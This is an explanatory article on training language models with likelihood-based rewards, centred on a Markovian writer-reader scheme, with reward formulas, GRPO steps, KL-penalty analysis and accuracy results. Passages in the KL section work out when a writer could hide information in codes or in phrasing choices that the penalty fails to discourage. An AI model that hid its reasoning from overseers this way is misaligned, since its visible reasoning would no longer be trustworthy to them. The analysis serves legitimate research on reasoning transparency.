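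With a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks whether the answer matches the reference exactly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong one in the correct format and 0 for one that the program could not read. With a probability reward, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. This equals the average score over many sampled answers from a check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but without the sampling noise. The log-probability reward is the logarithm of that probability. Neither likelihood reward requires the model to write an answer, because one pass over the reference answer gives the score.

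They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The model wrote 32 texts for each question, and each text's score was taken relative to the average score of the other 31. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always takes its most probable next token ("greedy"), and then when it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Each figure for a trained model is an average over two runs.

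| Model and problems | Before training | Right-or-wrong | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

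The three rewards perform almost equally on greedy answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the likelihood rewards do better than the right-or-wrong one, but the gap exceeds two points only for Llama on DeepScaleR, and the log-probability reward is slightly behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four texts per question instead of 32, the log-probability reward trailed the right-or-wrong reward in three of the four cases.

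The choice of reward matters much more when answers are sampled. Sampling lowers accuracy by 9 to 14 points with the log-probability reward but barely changes it with the other two. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest among alternatives, its greedy answer is always right, but its sampled answer is right only 60% of the time.

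This hedging lowers perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. For Llama on MATH, perplexity on the reference answers fell from 67.3 to 2.2 with the log-probability reward, to 7.1 with the probability reward, and to 13.9 with the right-or-wrong reward. A model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues fine-tuned to answer without reasoning reached 2.6. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, training with the right-or-wrong reward raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9.

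Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, a reward that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It takes the logarithm of the average probability over a group of texts, instead of averaging the logarithms, so one very bad text lowers the reward much less. For example, if one text gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average logarithm is −3.5, but the logarithm of the average is −0.8. With greedily decoded answers and groups of four texts, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability.

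The logarithm probably has a different effect in the Markovian scheme, because the frozen reader cannot learn to hedge. Only the writer can make the prediction less confident, for instance by leaving out a doubtful total or flagging it as doubtful. Flagging doubt might help an overseer, but leaving out the conclusion would not.

### Reasoning that shrinks

The difference between the probability and log-probability rewards is larger for long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long responses, and about 50,000 theorem proofs. No program can check such answers by comparing them with a reference. The untrained Llama's average log-probability on the proofs is about −1.29 per token, so a proof of 100 tokens would have a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁶, and a plain probability reward would be effectively zero for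 every text. Training with that reward left Llama's perplexity on the proofs at its starting value of 3.62, while training with the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04.

That improvement came from the models learning to predict the answers directly, as in ordinary supervised training, not from better reasoning. Under the log-probability reward, Llama's reasoning on the proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. On Alpaca, Llama's fell from 134 to 14 and Qwen's from 84 to 17. These counts include 5 formatting tokens that are present even without any reasoning, so training had removed nearly all of it. In all four cases, the final perplexity was practically identical to that of a model fine-tuned to answer directly.

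On MATH and DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward also shortened the reasoning at first, but the reasoning later grew back. Qwen's reasoning on MATH went from 222 tokens before training to 381 at the end. The right-or-wrong and probability rewards did not cause this initial drop.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial shortening to the untrained models. They generated 1,000 reasoning texts for each of 100 problems and compared the length of each text with the log-probability of the correct answer after it. On the proofs, longer texts tended to make the answer less likely than shorter texts for the same question, although the correlation across all questions was slightly positive. The correlation within a question matters more because training compares each text with others for the same question. The pattern disappeared with plain probabilities, which were so small that the differences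 between them were tiny too.

Tang and colleagues tried several remedies. A stronger KL penalty and an added penalty for texts below a minimum length both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely. They also gave the model a warm start by fine-tuning it to answer after its own reasoning texts. This kept the length at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to that of the directly fine-tuned model. They eventually beat direct fine-tuning on long answers with JEPO, but trained for about ten times as long.

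Nobody has established why the reasoning recovers only for short answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete explanation, but suggest that a model writing a long answer may not need separate reasoning because it can compute internally over many passes, while a short answer gives it few.

Kwiatkowski's models fell back on answering from the question alone, which a Markovian reader cannot do. The same pressure towards brevity would more likely lead a Markovian writer to produce a bare answer or a few useful facts than an empty text.

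### Explanations scored by a student model

Several other schemes, including GeneralThinker (2026), reward reasoning by its effect on likelihood. During pretraining, RLP (2025) rewards a chain of thought for how much it raises the log-likelihood of the next tokens in ordinary text, compared with predicting them without it. Two others are closer to the Markovian scheme because a separate model with fixed weights supplies the likelihood, though in both that model sees the question.

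Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a "teacher" whose explanations will serve as training data for other models. The teacher receives the question together with its solution and has to write an explanation that connects them. A student model then receives the question and the explanation, and the teacher earns a reward for how probable the student finds the solution:

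r_SS = average of ln π_s(token) + α × minimum of ln π_s(token)

Here π_s(token) is the probability the student assigns to each token of the solution. The minimum, with α = 0.01, makes one very unlikely token count even in a long solution.

Since the teacher already has the solution, the easiest way to earn this reward is to repeat it. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a second term, r_KL, which compares how likely the teacher and the student each find the words of the explanation. The teacher's probabilities take the solution into account, while the student's depend only on the question and the explanation so far. The complete reward is

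r = r_SS − λ × r_KL, with λ = 3

If the explanation states 108 before any working, the teacher might give that token a probability of 0.99 and the student only 0.01. The divergence at that token would be about 4.5 nats. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is only 0.009, so r_KL also includes the largest divergence at any single token, again weighted by 0.01.

This term resembles the measure of length that made worked steps shorter than a bare answer, but it uses the student instead of the untrained writer. Each step must be one that a reader of the question could have predicted. The KL penalty in the Markovian scheme also discourages unlikely leaps, but it measures them against the untrained writer, and the group introduced it mainly to keep training stable. A teacher, unlike a Markovian writer, always has the answer, so Cetin and colleagues needed a term to discourage simply stating it.

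Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher, starting from a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. The student used to compute the reward was another model of the same size and family, which had already learned from reasoning texts. The trained teacher then wrote explanations for the same problems, and the researchers fine-tuned new students on them. They compared these students with others trained on cleaned-up reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

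Averaged over three tests (competition mathematics, the MATH problems and graduate-level science questions), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 39.2% before fine-tuning, 49.5% after training on the teacher's explanations and 46.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's. With only 1,000 training examples, it scored 47.4% and 42.4%. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.2% and 71.5% with the full data. The leads are consistent but often small. Each competition problem is worth 3.3 points, and the smaller student's lead there with the full data was a single problem. On a further test, of coding, the smaller student scored 34.6% with the teacher's explanations and 36.1% with DeepSeek-R1's.

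They tested the reward most directly before reinforcement learning started. The teacher wrote 16 explanations for every problem, and they ranked these by reward and built 16 training sets, one from each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked sets did better, with a correlation above 0.89 between rank and performance. This is good evidence that the likelihood a fixed reader assigns to the answer can identify explanations that teach well. But the result is an average over thousands of problems, so it doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring of two explanations for the same problem is better. The reward they tested also included the penalty for leaps. Without that penalty, an explanation that repeated the solution would have ranked highly.

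Cetin and colleagues report that changing the student hardly altered the rewards. But the alternative they tried was a Qwen model of the same size trained on fewer examples, so the result is weak evidence about readers from other model families. They also found that a poor balance between the parts of the reward led to repetition and overly long explanations.

### Plans scored by a story model

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a writer to plan the next chapter of a novel. Stories have no correct answer, so the published chapter is used instead. The writer receives an outline of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter, and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and ends with a detailed plan. The reader, a frozen copy of the model from before training, receives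 the same story information and the plan, but not the reasoning. The reward depends on how well the reader predicts the published chapter.

Gurung and Lapata call this reward Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement, or VR-CLI. It starts from the percentage by which the plan lowers the reader's perplexity on the real chapter:

I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

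This is a rescaled version of the Markovian reward. If R is the gain in log-likelihood over a chapter of n tokens, the percentage improvement is I = 100 × (1 − e^(−R/n)). An improvement of 2% is about 0.02 nats per token, or about 40 nats over 2,000 tokens. But Gurung and Lapata use a different baseline, comparing the plan with no plan, so a positive score means the plan made the chapter easier to predict. On average, plans from the untrained model made the real chapter slightly harder to predict, with an improvement of −0.06%.

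Because large improvements were rare at first, Gurung and Lapata converted the percentage into a stepped reward. An improvement below 0.05% gets 0, one from 0.05% to 1% gets 0.5, one from 1% to 2% gets 0.9, and anything higher gets 1. Even a barely useful plan gets half the maximum, which gives training something to reinforce early. This is one way to supply the partial credit that the arithmetic task lacked, but it rewards a 5% improvement no more than one just over 2%.

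The study used 30 books published in or after 2024, 22 of them for training, which gave 1,004 chapters. People working in creative writing then compared pairs of chapters generated by Qwen 2.5 models of 7 billion parameters. The probability that they preferred a chapter based on the trained writer's plan was 76.5% against a chapter written without a plan, and 64.7% against one based on an untrained writer's plan. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements, so the second figure could easily be chance. On characters, the judges slightly preferred the chapters written without a plan. In initial tests, people almost always preferred the real chapter to anything a model wrote.

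The reward tracked human preferences only loosely. Over 60 comparisons, the rank correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the human choice was 0.33, which is unlikely to be chance but leaves most of the variation in preference unexplained. Predicting what one author wrote is only a rough measure of writing well, whereas in arithmetic the correct total is exactly what people want.

A follow-up, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), reports that the reasoning trained on this reward was highly repetitive. The paper adds a contrastive term, which measures how much each plan helps the reader predict a random chapter from a different book and subtracts a weighted share of that improvement from the reward. This lowers the reward for generic advice that would suit any novel, and the plans became more diverse after training.

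The Markovian reward does not subtract the help a text gives with the answer to a different question, and its baseline text does not correct for this. A writer that learns to tell the reader "the answer is a three-digit number" earns reward on every sum if the untrained writer omits that hint. Testing each text against the answer to a different question would reveal this part of the gain, since the hint would help there too. But subtracting the log-likelihood of that other answer would require a limit. A text that makes the reader certain of 824 makes almost any other total extremely unlikely, so without a limit the writer could earn more by making the other answer unlikely than by making the correct one likely.

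## The training step and its stability

The reward scores each text, and the training step uses these scores to update the weights. Viteri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and one left the model with no correct answers on GSM8K or on SVAMP, another set of short arithmetic word problems.

The 2026 version uses an adapted form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the DeepSeekMath model. GRPO samples several responses to one question and scores each against the others, so it needs no second network to estimate how good a response is. In *GRPO++*, Wolfe describes it as the method behind most open-source reasoning models and warns that its plain form has subtle problems, especially at scale.

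### Algorithm 1, line by line

Each round of training uses a single question. In the earlier notation, where u is the writer, π is the reader and a prime marks the untrained model, Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

1. Draw a question q and its correct answer a, and fill the batch with B copies of them.
2. Have the writer sample one text for each copy, T₁ to T_B. Sampling is random, so the texts differ although the questions do not.
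3. Have the untrained model write one baseline text, T′, for the whole batch.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the answer after each of the writer's texts: r_i = ln π(a | T_i).
5. Compute the same quantity for the baseline text with the untrained reader: b = ln π′(a | T′).
6. Subtract to get the rewards: R_i = r_i − b.
7. Standardise the rewards within the batch: A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε). Here μ is the average reward in the batch, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the text's advantage.
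8. Compute three losses for each text, add them, average over the batch and update the weights.

A loss is a quantity that training tries to lower. The three losses are

policy gradient: −ln u(T_i | q) × A_i

reader gradient: −A_i

KL penalty: 0.1 × KL(u ‖ u′)

Suppose the answer has log-likelihoods of −0.2, −1.0, −3.0 and −5.8 after the four texts in a batch, and −4 after the baseline text. Subtracting the baseline gives rewards with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.16.

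| Text | Log-likelihood of the answer | Probability of the answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | −0.2 | 0.82 | 3.8 | 1.06 |
| T₂ | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| T₃ | −3.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.23 |
| T₄ | −5.8 | 0.003 | −1.8 | −1.53 |

The policy gradient treats each text's advantage as a fixed number and changes the text's log-probability in proportion to it. The writer becomes more likely to produce T₁ and T₂, slightly less likely to produce T₃, and much less likely to produce T₄. Because the model generalises, the update also affects similar texts, such as others that set out each addition on its own line.

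The update includes a reader gradient, which the paper calls the actor-reward gradient, because the same weights write the texts and read them. Changing the weights affects both which texts the model writes and how well it predicts the answer from them. The policy gradient accounts for the first effect and the reader gradient for the second, and Viteri and colleagues weight the two gradients equally.

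The loss −A_i has an effect only if the gradient computation treats μ and σ as constants, because the advantages in a batch always sum to zero. Each text then contributes the gradient of ln π(a | T_i) divided by σ, which trains the model to predict the correct answer from all four texts, including T₄. With a frozen reader, this loss disappears.

Standardising limits how much a single very bad text can affect the update. A text that leads the reader to a confident mistake could have a log-likelihood of −20 and a reward of −16, but in a batch of four, no advantage can exceed √3 ≈ 1.73 in magnitude. Such a text still distorts the comparison among the others. If T₄ scored −20 instead of −5.8, the advantages would be 0.72, 0.62, 0.38 and −1.72. The update would then make T₃ more likely, and the gap between T₁ and T₃ would shrink from 1.30 to 0.34.

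The opposite problem arises when the texts are almost equally good. Log-likelihoods of −0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and −0.03 all mean that the reader is about 98% sure of the answer, yet the best and worst texts get advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. The update then gives these trivial differences as much weight as the large ones in the table. The reader gradient also grows, because it contains a factor of 1/σ.

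### Why the baseline text makes no difference to the update

All the texts in a batch answer the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the same b from each of their scores. The average reward is therefore the average log-likelihood r̄ minus b, and b cancels:

R_i − μ = (r_i − b) − (r̄ − b) = r_i − r̄

Subtracting a constant does not change the standard deviation either, so A_i depends only on the log-likelihoods of the writer's own texts. With a baseline of −10 instead of −4, the four rewards in the example would be 9.8, 9.0, 7.0 and 4.2, and the advantages would be the same. The baseline also has no effect on the reader gradient, because the untrained model's score does not depend on the weights being trained.

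Viteri and colleagues add the subtraction as an extra step before GRPO's averaging. In this algorithm, it affects only what they report. The average reward of 1.5 nats in the example means that the answer is typically e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as probable after the trained writer's texts as after the baseline text, which is a useful measure of progress. But this comparison does not guide the update. For example, T₃ is one nat better than the baseline text, and training still makes it less likely because T₁ and T₂ are better.

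With four sampled texts, the baseline text is one fifth of the text generated in each round. Generating it only in occasional test rounds would save some computation without changing what the model learns. The untrained model would still have to process the writer's texts, because the KL penalty is computed from its probabilities.

### What the KL penalty rewards

The effect of the KL penalty is easiest to see in an idealised version of the scheme. Suppose that the reader is frozen, that there is no standardisation, and that each question has one correct answer. For a given question, training then maximises

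J = Σ u(T | q) × ln π(a | T) − β × Σ u(T | q) × ln [u(T | q) / u′(T | q)]

where the sums run over all possible texts T. The baseline score is constant and drops out. Now define a distribution over texts

u*(T | q) = u′(T | q) × π(a | T)^(1/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for ln π(a | T) and substituting it into J gives

J = β ln Z − β × KL(u ‖ u*)

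Only the last term depends on the writer. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible writer is u*. The probability that u* produces a text is proportional to the untrained model's probability of producing it, times the reader's probability for the answer raised to the power 1/β.

With β = 1, we could sample from this formula's distribution by having the untrained model write a text, sampling an answer from the reader, and keeping the text only if the answer is correct. With β = 0.1, the weight in Algorithm 1, the power is 10, so we would keep the text only if the reader answered correctly ten times in a row. A text that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 passes this test 35% of the time, while one that gives it 0.5 passes about once in a thousand tries.

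So the optimal writer favors texts that the untrained model might have written anyway and that make the answer easy to predict. Earlier we supposed that the untrained model has a 0.9 chance of writing each of fourteen correct additions, and a one in a thousand chance of stating the correct total immediately. If the reader is equally sure of the answer after either text, the optimal writer produces the worked steps 229 times as often as the bare answer. The bare answer would be more common only if it made the reader's probability for the correct answer more than 1.72 times what it is after the worked steps, for example 0.99 instead of 0.57.

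The same calculation shows how strongly the penalty discourages odd codes. A code that the untrained model is less likely to write than ordinary working can still be as common in the optimum if it raises the answer's log-likelihood enough. With β = 0.1, each extra nat of the answer's log-likelihood offsets ten nats of lower log-probability under the untrained model. If ordinary working already gives the answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect code can add only 0.105 nats. It would then be as common as the ordinary working only if the untrained model were at least a third as likely to write it, and few strange strings are that likely.

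But a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If ordinary text leaves the answer at one chance in a thousand, a code can raise its log-probability by up to 6.9 nats, which offsets 69 nats of unnaturalness. The gain can be larger for long answers. In the Wikipedia task, if a code adds 0.1 nats for each of the 100 predicted tokens and the reward sums these gains, as in the paper's formula, the total is 10 nats. Each of the optimal writer's 50 tokens can then be about seven times less probable than an ordinary one, which could be enough to allow telegraphic notes. Viteri and colleagues say only that the penalty discourages hidden encodings, and the formula supports that claim.

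The penalty also depends only on how improbable a text is, so it is no larger for a hidden signal than for an equally improbable open statement. Suppose a harmless sentence has a thousand equally natural phrasings, and a writer signals a three-digit total by choosing among them. This adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of KL divergence, the same as openly stating a total that the untrained model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing. With β = 0.1, the penalty in either case is 0.69 nats of reward, and the possible gain is up to 6.9 nats. The signal produces this gain only if the reader knows the convention or can learn it.

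Viteri and colleagues interpret the penalty as the text's code length, −ln u′(T | q), the same measure used in the description-length argument. Strictly, the KL divergence is the average of these lengths minus the entropy of the writer's distribution, which measures how varied its texts are. The interpretation fits exactly only when β = 1, because a real code would count a nat of text the same as a nat of the answer. At β = 0.1, a nat of text counts a tenth as much, so the writer can use much longer descriptions for small improvements in the prediction.

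The actual algorithm departs from this ideal. In the 2026 version the reader also trains, so π changes while the writer adapts to it. The formula also assumes that the writer can produce any distribution over texts. Filtering the untrained model's texts requires knowing the correct answer, but the writer sees only the question, so it can approach u* only as far as it can work out which texts will lead to the right answer. If it often adds numbers incorrectly, for example, no setting of β will make its totals reliable.

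Standardisation also changes the effective weight of the penalty. Dividing the rewards by σ has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by σ. In the example batch, the effective weight is 0.1 × 2.16 ≈ 0.22, which corresponds to a power of about 4.6 instead of 10. When the texts in a batch score almost alike, for instance when σ = 0.05, the effective weight falls to 0.005 and the power rises to 200. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the reward on questions where the writer's texts are already consistent, which include most of the easy ones. These are also the questions where giving only the answer incurs the smallest penalty.

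### Expert iteration, plain policy gradient and PPO

The group's earlier versions used other training methods. In the 2025 version, Viteri and colleagues compare three, all with the same objective.

Expert iteration trains the model on those of its own texts whose reward exceeds a threshold, which makes them more likely. If the threshold were one standard deviation above the average reward, only T₁ in the example batch would pass. The method is stable because the model imitates only high-reward texts. But it learns nothing from T₂, which is fairly good, and has no direct way to make a text like T₄ less likely.

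Plain policy gradient also uses the size of the reward. One variant in the 2026 version compares each reward with a moving average of recent rewards instead of with other texts for the same question. Training with this variant collapsed, and accuracy fell from the untrained model's 19.6% on GSM8K and 18.0% on SVAMP to 0.0% on both.

The paper's numbers don't establish the cause, but one plausible cause is that a moving average mixes questions of different difficulty. Suppose every text for an easy question scores −0.1, every text for a hard question scores −5, and the moving average is −2.5. The update then makes all texts for the easy question more likely, even the worst, and all texts for the hard question less likely, even the best. Subtracting the baseline text's score helps here because it adjusts for difficulty. If the baseline text scores −0.2 on the easy question and −5.5 on the hard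 one, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, and most of the difference between the questions disappears.

The other possible cause is a feedback loop. Making a text less likely moves probability to other texts, and some of it can go to nonsense. If the writer then produces more nonsense, its rewards fall further below the moving average, and the next updates push the writer away from whatever it wrote without pushing it toward anything better. Standardising within a batch makes this less likely, because the advantages add up to zero and some text always gets a positive one.

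A collapse in one configuration doesn't show that a moving average can't work, since a smaller learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might have prevented it. The same experiments include a variant labelled "Unnorm", but the paper doesn't define it, so its results can't help identify what caused the collapse.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far each update can move the model. It uses the ratio between the probability that the model now gives to what it wrote and the probability it gave when it wrote it:

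ρ = u_new(T | q) / u_old(T | q)

The objective is the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The experimenter chooses this ε, which is different from the tiny constant in Algorithm 1. In the 2024 version, Viteri and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so once the update has made a good piece of text 10% more probable, increasing its probability further no longer improves the objective. PPO usually also trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward, to measure whether a text did better than expected. GRPO instead compares each text with the others for the same question.

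In the 2025 version, PPO was the most robust of the three on arithmetic, although the best method varied by dataset. The 2026 result tables do not include PPO, and the 2026 version also added the reader gradient, so we can't say whether the GRPO-style recipe is better than the PPO recipe it replaced.

### Keeping the runs from diverging

Training in the 2024 version improved the writer for a while but diverged late in the run. In that version's appendix, Viteri and colleagues report what helped or hurt, mostly as brief observations without measurements.

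The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, had to be exactly 1. At 1, the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more common. The texts grew less random during training if the temperature was below 1 and more random if it was above 1, and either change eventually made the model worse.

Sampling at a low temperature could make the model lose variety over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and both lead to equally good texts. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word appears 69% of the time. If training moves the model to match its own samples, the word's probability rises to 0.69, and in the next round it appears 83% of the time. After a few rounds the model almost never uses the other word. Adding a loss term that acts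 directly on randomness caused a similar problem, as did always choosing the most probable token. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations, made exploration worse because the texts stayed close to those the model already gave high probability.

Mixing sums of different lengths, from 2 to 15 terms, made training slightly more stable. The group doesn't explain why, but short sums may provide the partial credit that long ones lack, since even a writer with weak arithmetic can usually add two numbers. Reusing old texts from a replay buffer did not seem to help.

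Viteri and colleagues also restricted how much of the model training could change. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA uses

W + P × Q

where P has d rows and r columns and Q has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank, and the group used 8. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, a square matrix of that size contains about 16.8 million weights, while its correction has about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Higher ranks tended to make training unstable in the 2024 version. A low rank probably helps by restricting the ways in which a run of bad updates can damage the model. It also makes the untrained model easy to recover, because removing the correction restores it exactly.

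The 2026 version clips the combined gradient at a length of 1.0, so if the gradient has length 8.0, the algorithm shrinks it to an eighth and keeps its direction. This limits the damage from the batches described above, where nearly identical rewards lead to a large reader gradient, but it doesn't make the direction of those updates any less noisy.

### Cost

Viteri and colleagues put the total cost of the 2026 experiments at about $20,000, with each run taking about ten hours. An academic group could afford that, but the experiments used models with around 8 billion weights that wrote short texts.

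Training takes more time and computation than ordinary language-model training, mostly because the model has to write the texts. When a model trains on existing text, it can predict every token in a single pass. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before, so a text of 150 tokens takes 150 passes in sequence. The model can write the texts in a batch side by side, which saves time but not computation. With four texts and a baseline text, each 150 tokens long, the models generate 750 tokens to learn from one arithmetic answer of two to four digits.

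In the 2025 version, the group acknowledges that these sequential steps are a serious disadvantage in training that otherwise runs in parallel, and concludes that the method would need "a high payoff in terms of interpretability or perplexity" to be feasible.

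## Accuracy and the texts the trained models write

The easiest benefit to check is accuracy, the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the writer's text. In the 2026 version, Viteri and colleagues measure it on five tasks: the long sums, the word problems of GSM8K and SVAMP, and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions that simple text search tends to get wrong, and MMLU contains four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

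The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the tasks. In the first column, the untrained model writes the text, and the same model answers from it without seeing the question.

| Task | Untrained | Markovian training | Non-Markovian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |

Accuracy almost triples on GSM8K and more than doubles on ARC-Challenge, and both gains are far too large to be chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if the evaluation used them all, the 95% interval around 57.1% is about 2.7 points on either side. By the same calculation, the control's 6.2-point lead on GSM8K is larger than the choice of test questions would explain. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 test questions, the Markovian model's 1.3-point lead could easily be chance.

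A reader that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the ARC-Challenge scores overstate how often the text helped. If the reader either gets the answer from the text or guesses, an accuracy of 36.1% means that the untrained model's text supplied the answer 15% of the time, and 79.9% means that the trained model's text did so 73% of the time. With this correction, the gain from training is 58 points instead of 44.

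### The gap to the control

Averaged over the five tasks, the control is ahead by 3.6 points. In the conference proceedings abstract, Viteri and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 4 points and describe it as the accuracy lost by hiding the question from the reader.

Most of the control's average lead of 3.6 points comes from MMLU, where it leads by 13.2 points. Without MMLU, the average gap would be about 1.2 points. The gaps on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge add up to 18.1 points, and the total across all five tasks is 18. The gaps on the other two tasks must therefore nearly cancel, with the Markovian model ahead on the sums and the control ahead by about as much on SVAMP.

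The control's reader can still work from the question if the text stops before reaching an answer or reaches a wrong one, which probably explains some of this pattern. On GSM8K, the control's lead is what we would expect if seeing the question let this reader correctly answer about one in seven of the questions that the Markovian model gets wrong. On the sums, seeing the question barely helps, because models of this size can rarely add a long list without intermediate steps, as Hanna and Corrado found. It should help more on MMLU, since many of the questions ask for facts that a model can recall immediately.

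ARC-Challenge doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its questions also mostly test knowledge, yet the Markovian model does as well as the control. Perhaps the writer nearly always settles on an option within its short text on ARC-Challenge but runs out of room on MMLU, whose questions are harder and sometimes much longer. Comparing the gap on short and long MMLU questions would test this.

In the conference listing, Viteri and colleagues call the control an upper bound. That would be true of an ideal reader, which could ignore the question and do no worse than without it, but it need not be true of a trained model. The control's writer is also trained with a different reward, which gives it less reason to put everything into the text, so it may write worse texts. On the sums and on ARC-Challenge, the control was level or behind.

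A gap of 3.6 points is also small compared with the variation between training runs. In the group's 2025 version, three runs of the same recipe on GSM8K ended up to 10.9 points apart. The 2026 runs used a different recipe and may vary less, but a difference of a few points between a trained model and a control would mean little without several runs of each.

### Why the untrained scores are so low

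On MMLU, the untrained model scores 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Either the untrained writer's texts mislead the reader, or the reader often doesn't answer with one of the four letters. A reader that guessed at random but failed to give a letter about 14% of the time would score 21.4%.

Untrained Llama scores 18.0% on SVAMP and 19.6% on GSM8K, although a typical SVAMP problem needs one operation and GSM8K problems need between two and eight. A model with any skill at arithmetic should do much better on SVAMP. So these starting scores are a poor measure of how well the model can reason. They mostly reflect the conditions, in which the untrained model writes a short text with no indication that its reader will not see the question.

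In the frog problem, the baseline text stops after setting up an equation and does not include what the question asked. In a Wikipedia sample, the untrained writer's notes reach the length limit and stop mid-sentence. A person writing a fixed-length note to a colleague would avoid both mistakes after one failed attempt. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning to finish in the space available and to include what the reader needs, rather than from learning to solve harder problems.

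It is hard to say how much comes from each, but the group's own experiments suggest that the conditions matter a great deal. In the 2025 version, the same Llama model, also untrained and without the question at the answering stage, started at 35.94% on GSM8K. That is 16 points higher than its start in the 2026 version, where training then added 37.5 points. The final accuracy and the comparison with the control are therefore more informative than the size of the gain.

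### A second model that fails on sums

Viteri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B, an Alibaba model with about half as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 0.5% of the sums correctly.

A more plausible cause than poor arithmetic is that the working doesn't fit in the writer's 150 tokens. Qwen's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, while Llama 3.1's puts up to three digits in one. The numbers in a line such as 499 + 44 = 543 take eight tokens for Qwen and three for Llama. Over fourteen lines, the difference is 70 tokens, nearly half of the limit. If poor arithmetic were the cause, the model would have to get each of the fourteen additions right only about 69% of the time (0.69^14 ≈ 0.005), which seems unlikely for a recent model adding two small numbers.

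Qwen3 models also tend to think at length before they answer, which would use up the limit even sooner. Either way, almost none of the early texts would reach the total. The writer would then learn very little from the reward, because it gives hardly any partial credit on sums.

This explanation is a guess until someone repeats the run with a higher token limit. If it is right, the failure depends on a setting that is easy to change. It would still be a reason for caution about the method, since a token limit that suits one model can leave another with nothing to reinforce.

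### The earlier runs with a frozen reader

For the 2025 version, Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K to write 150-token texts for a frozen reader. Accuracy rose from 35.94% to 69.14%, 62.85% and 58.23% in the three runs. These percentages match 474 correct answers out of 1,319 before training and 912, 829 and 768 after it, so the evaluation almost certainly used the whole test set.

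The abstract reports an improvement of 33.2 points, which is the result of the best run. The three runs improved by 27.5 points on average, to a mean final accuracy of 63.4%. The choice of test questions accounts for about 2.5 points on either side of each score, so most of the spread comes from differences between the runs. With only three runs that far apart, a 95% interval for the average final accuracy goes from about 50% to 77%. The group states that it made four runs of every configuration but reports three for GSM8K.

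Almost every part of the training recipe differed from the 2026 version. The writer sampled its texts at a temperature of 2.0, which made them more varied. A choice that the model would make 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 happens only 75% of the time at 2. The update then used only texts whose reward was at least 2.2 standard deviations above the average of earlier rewards, which would be about 14 texts in a thousand if rewards followed a normal distribution.

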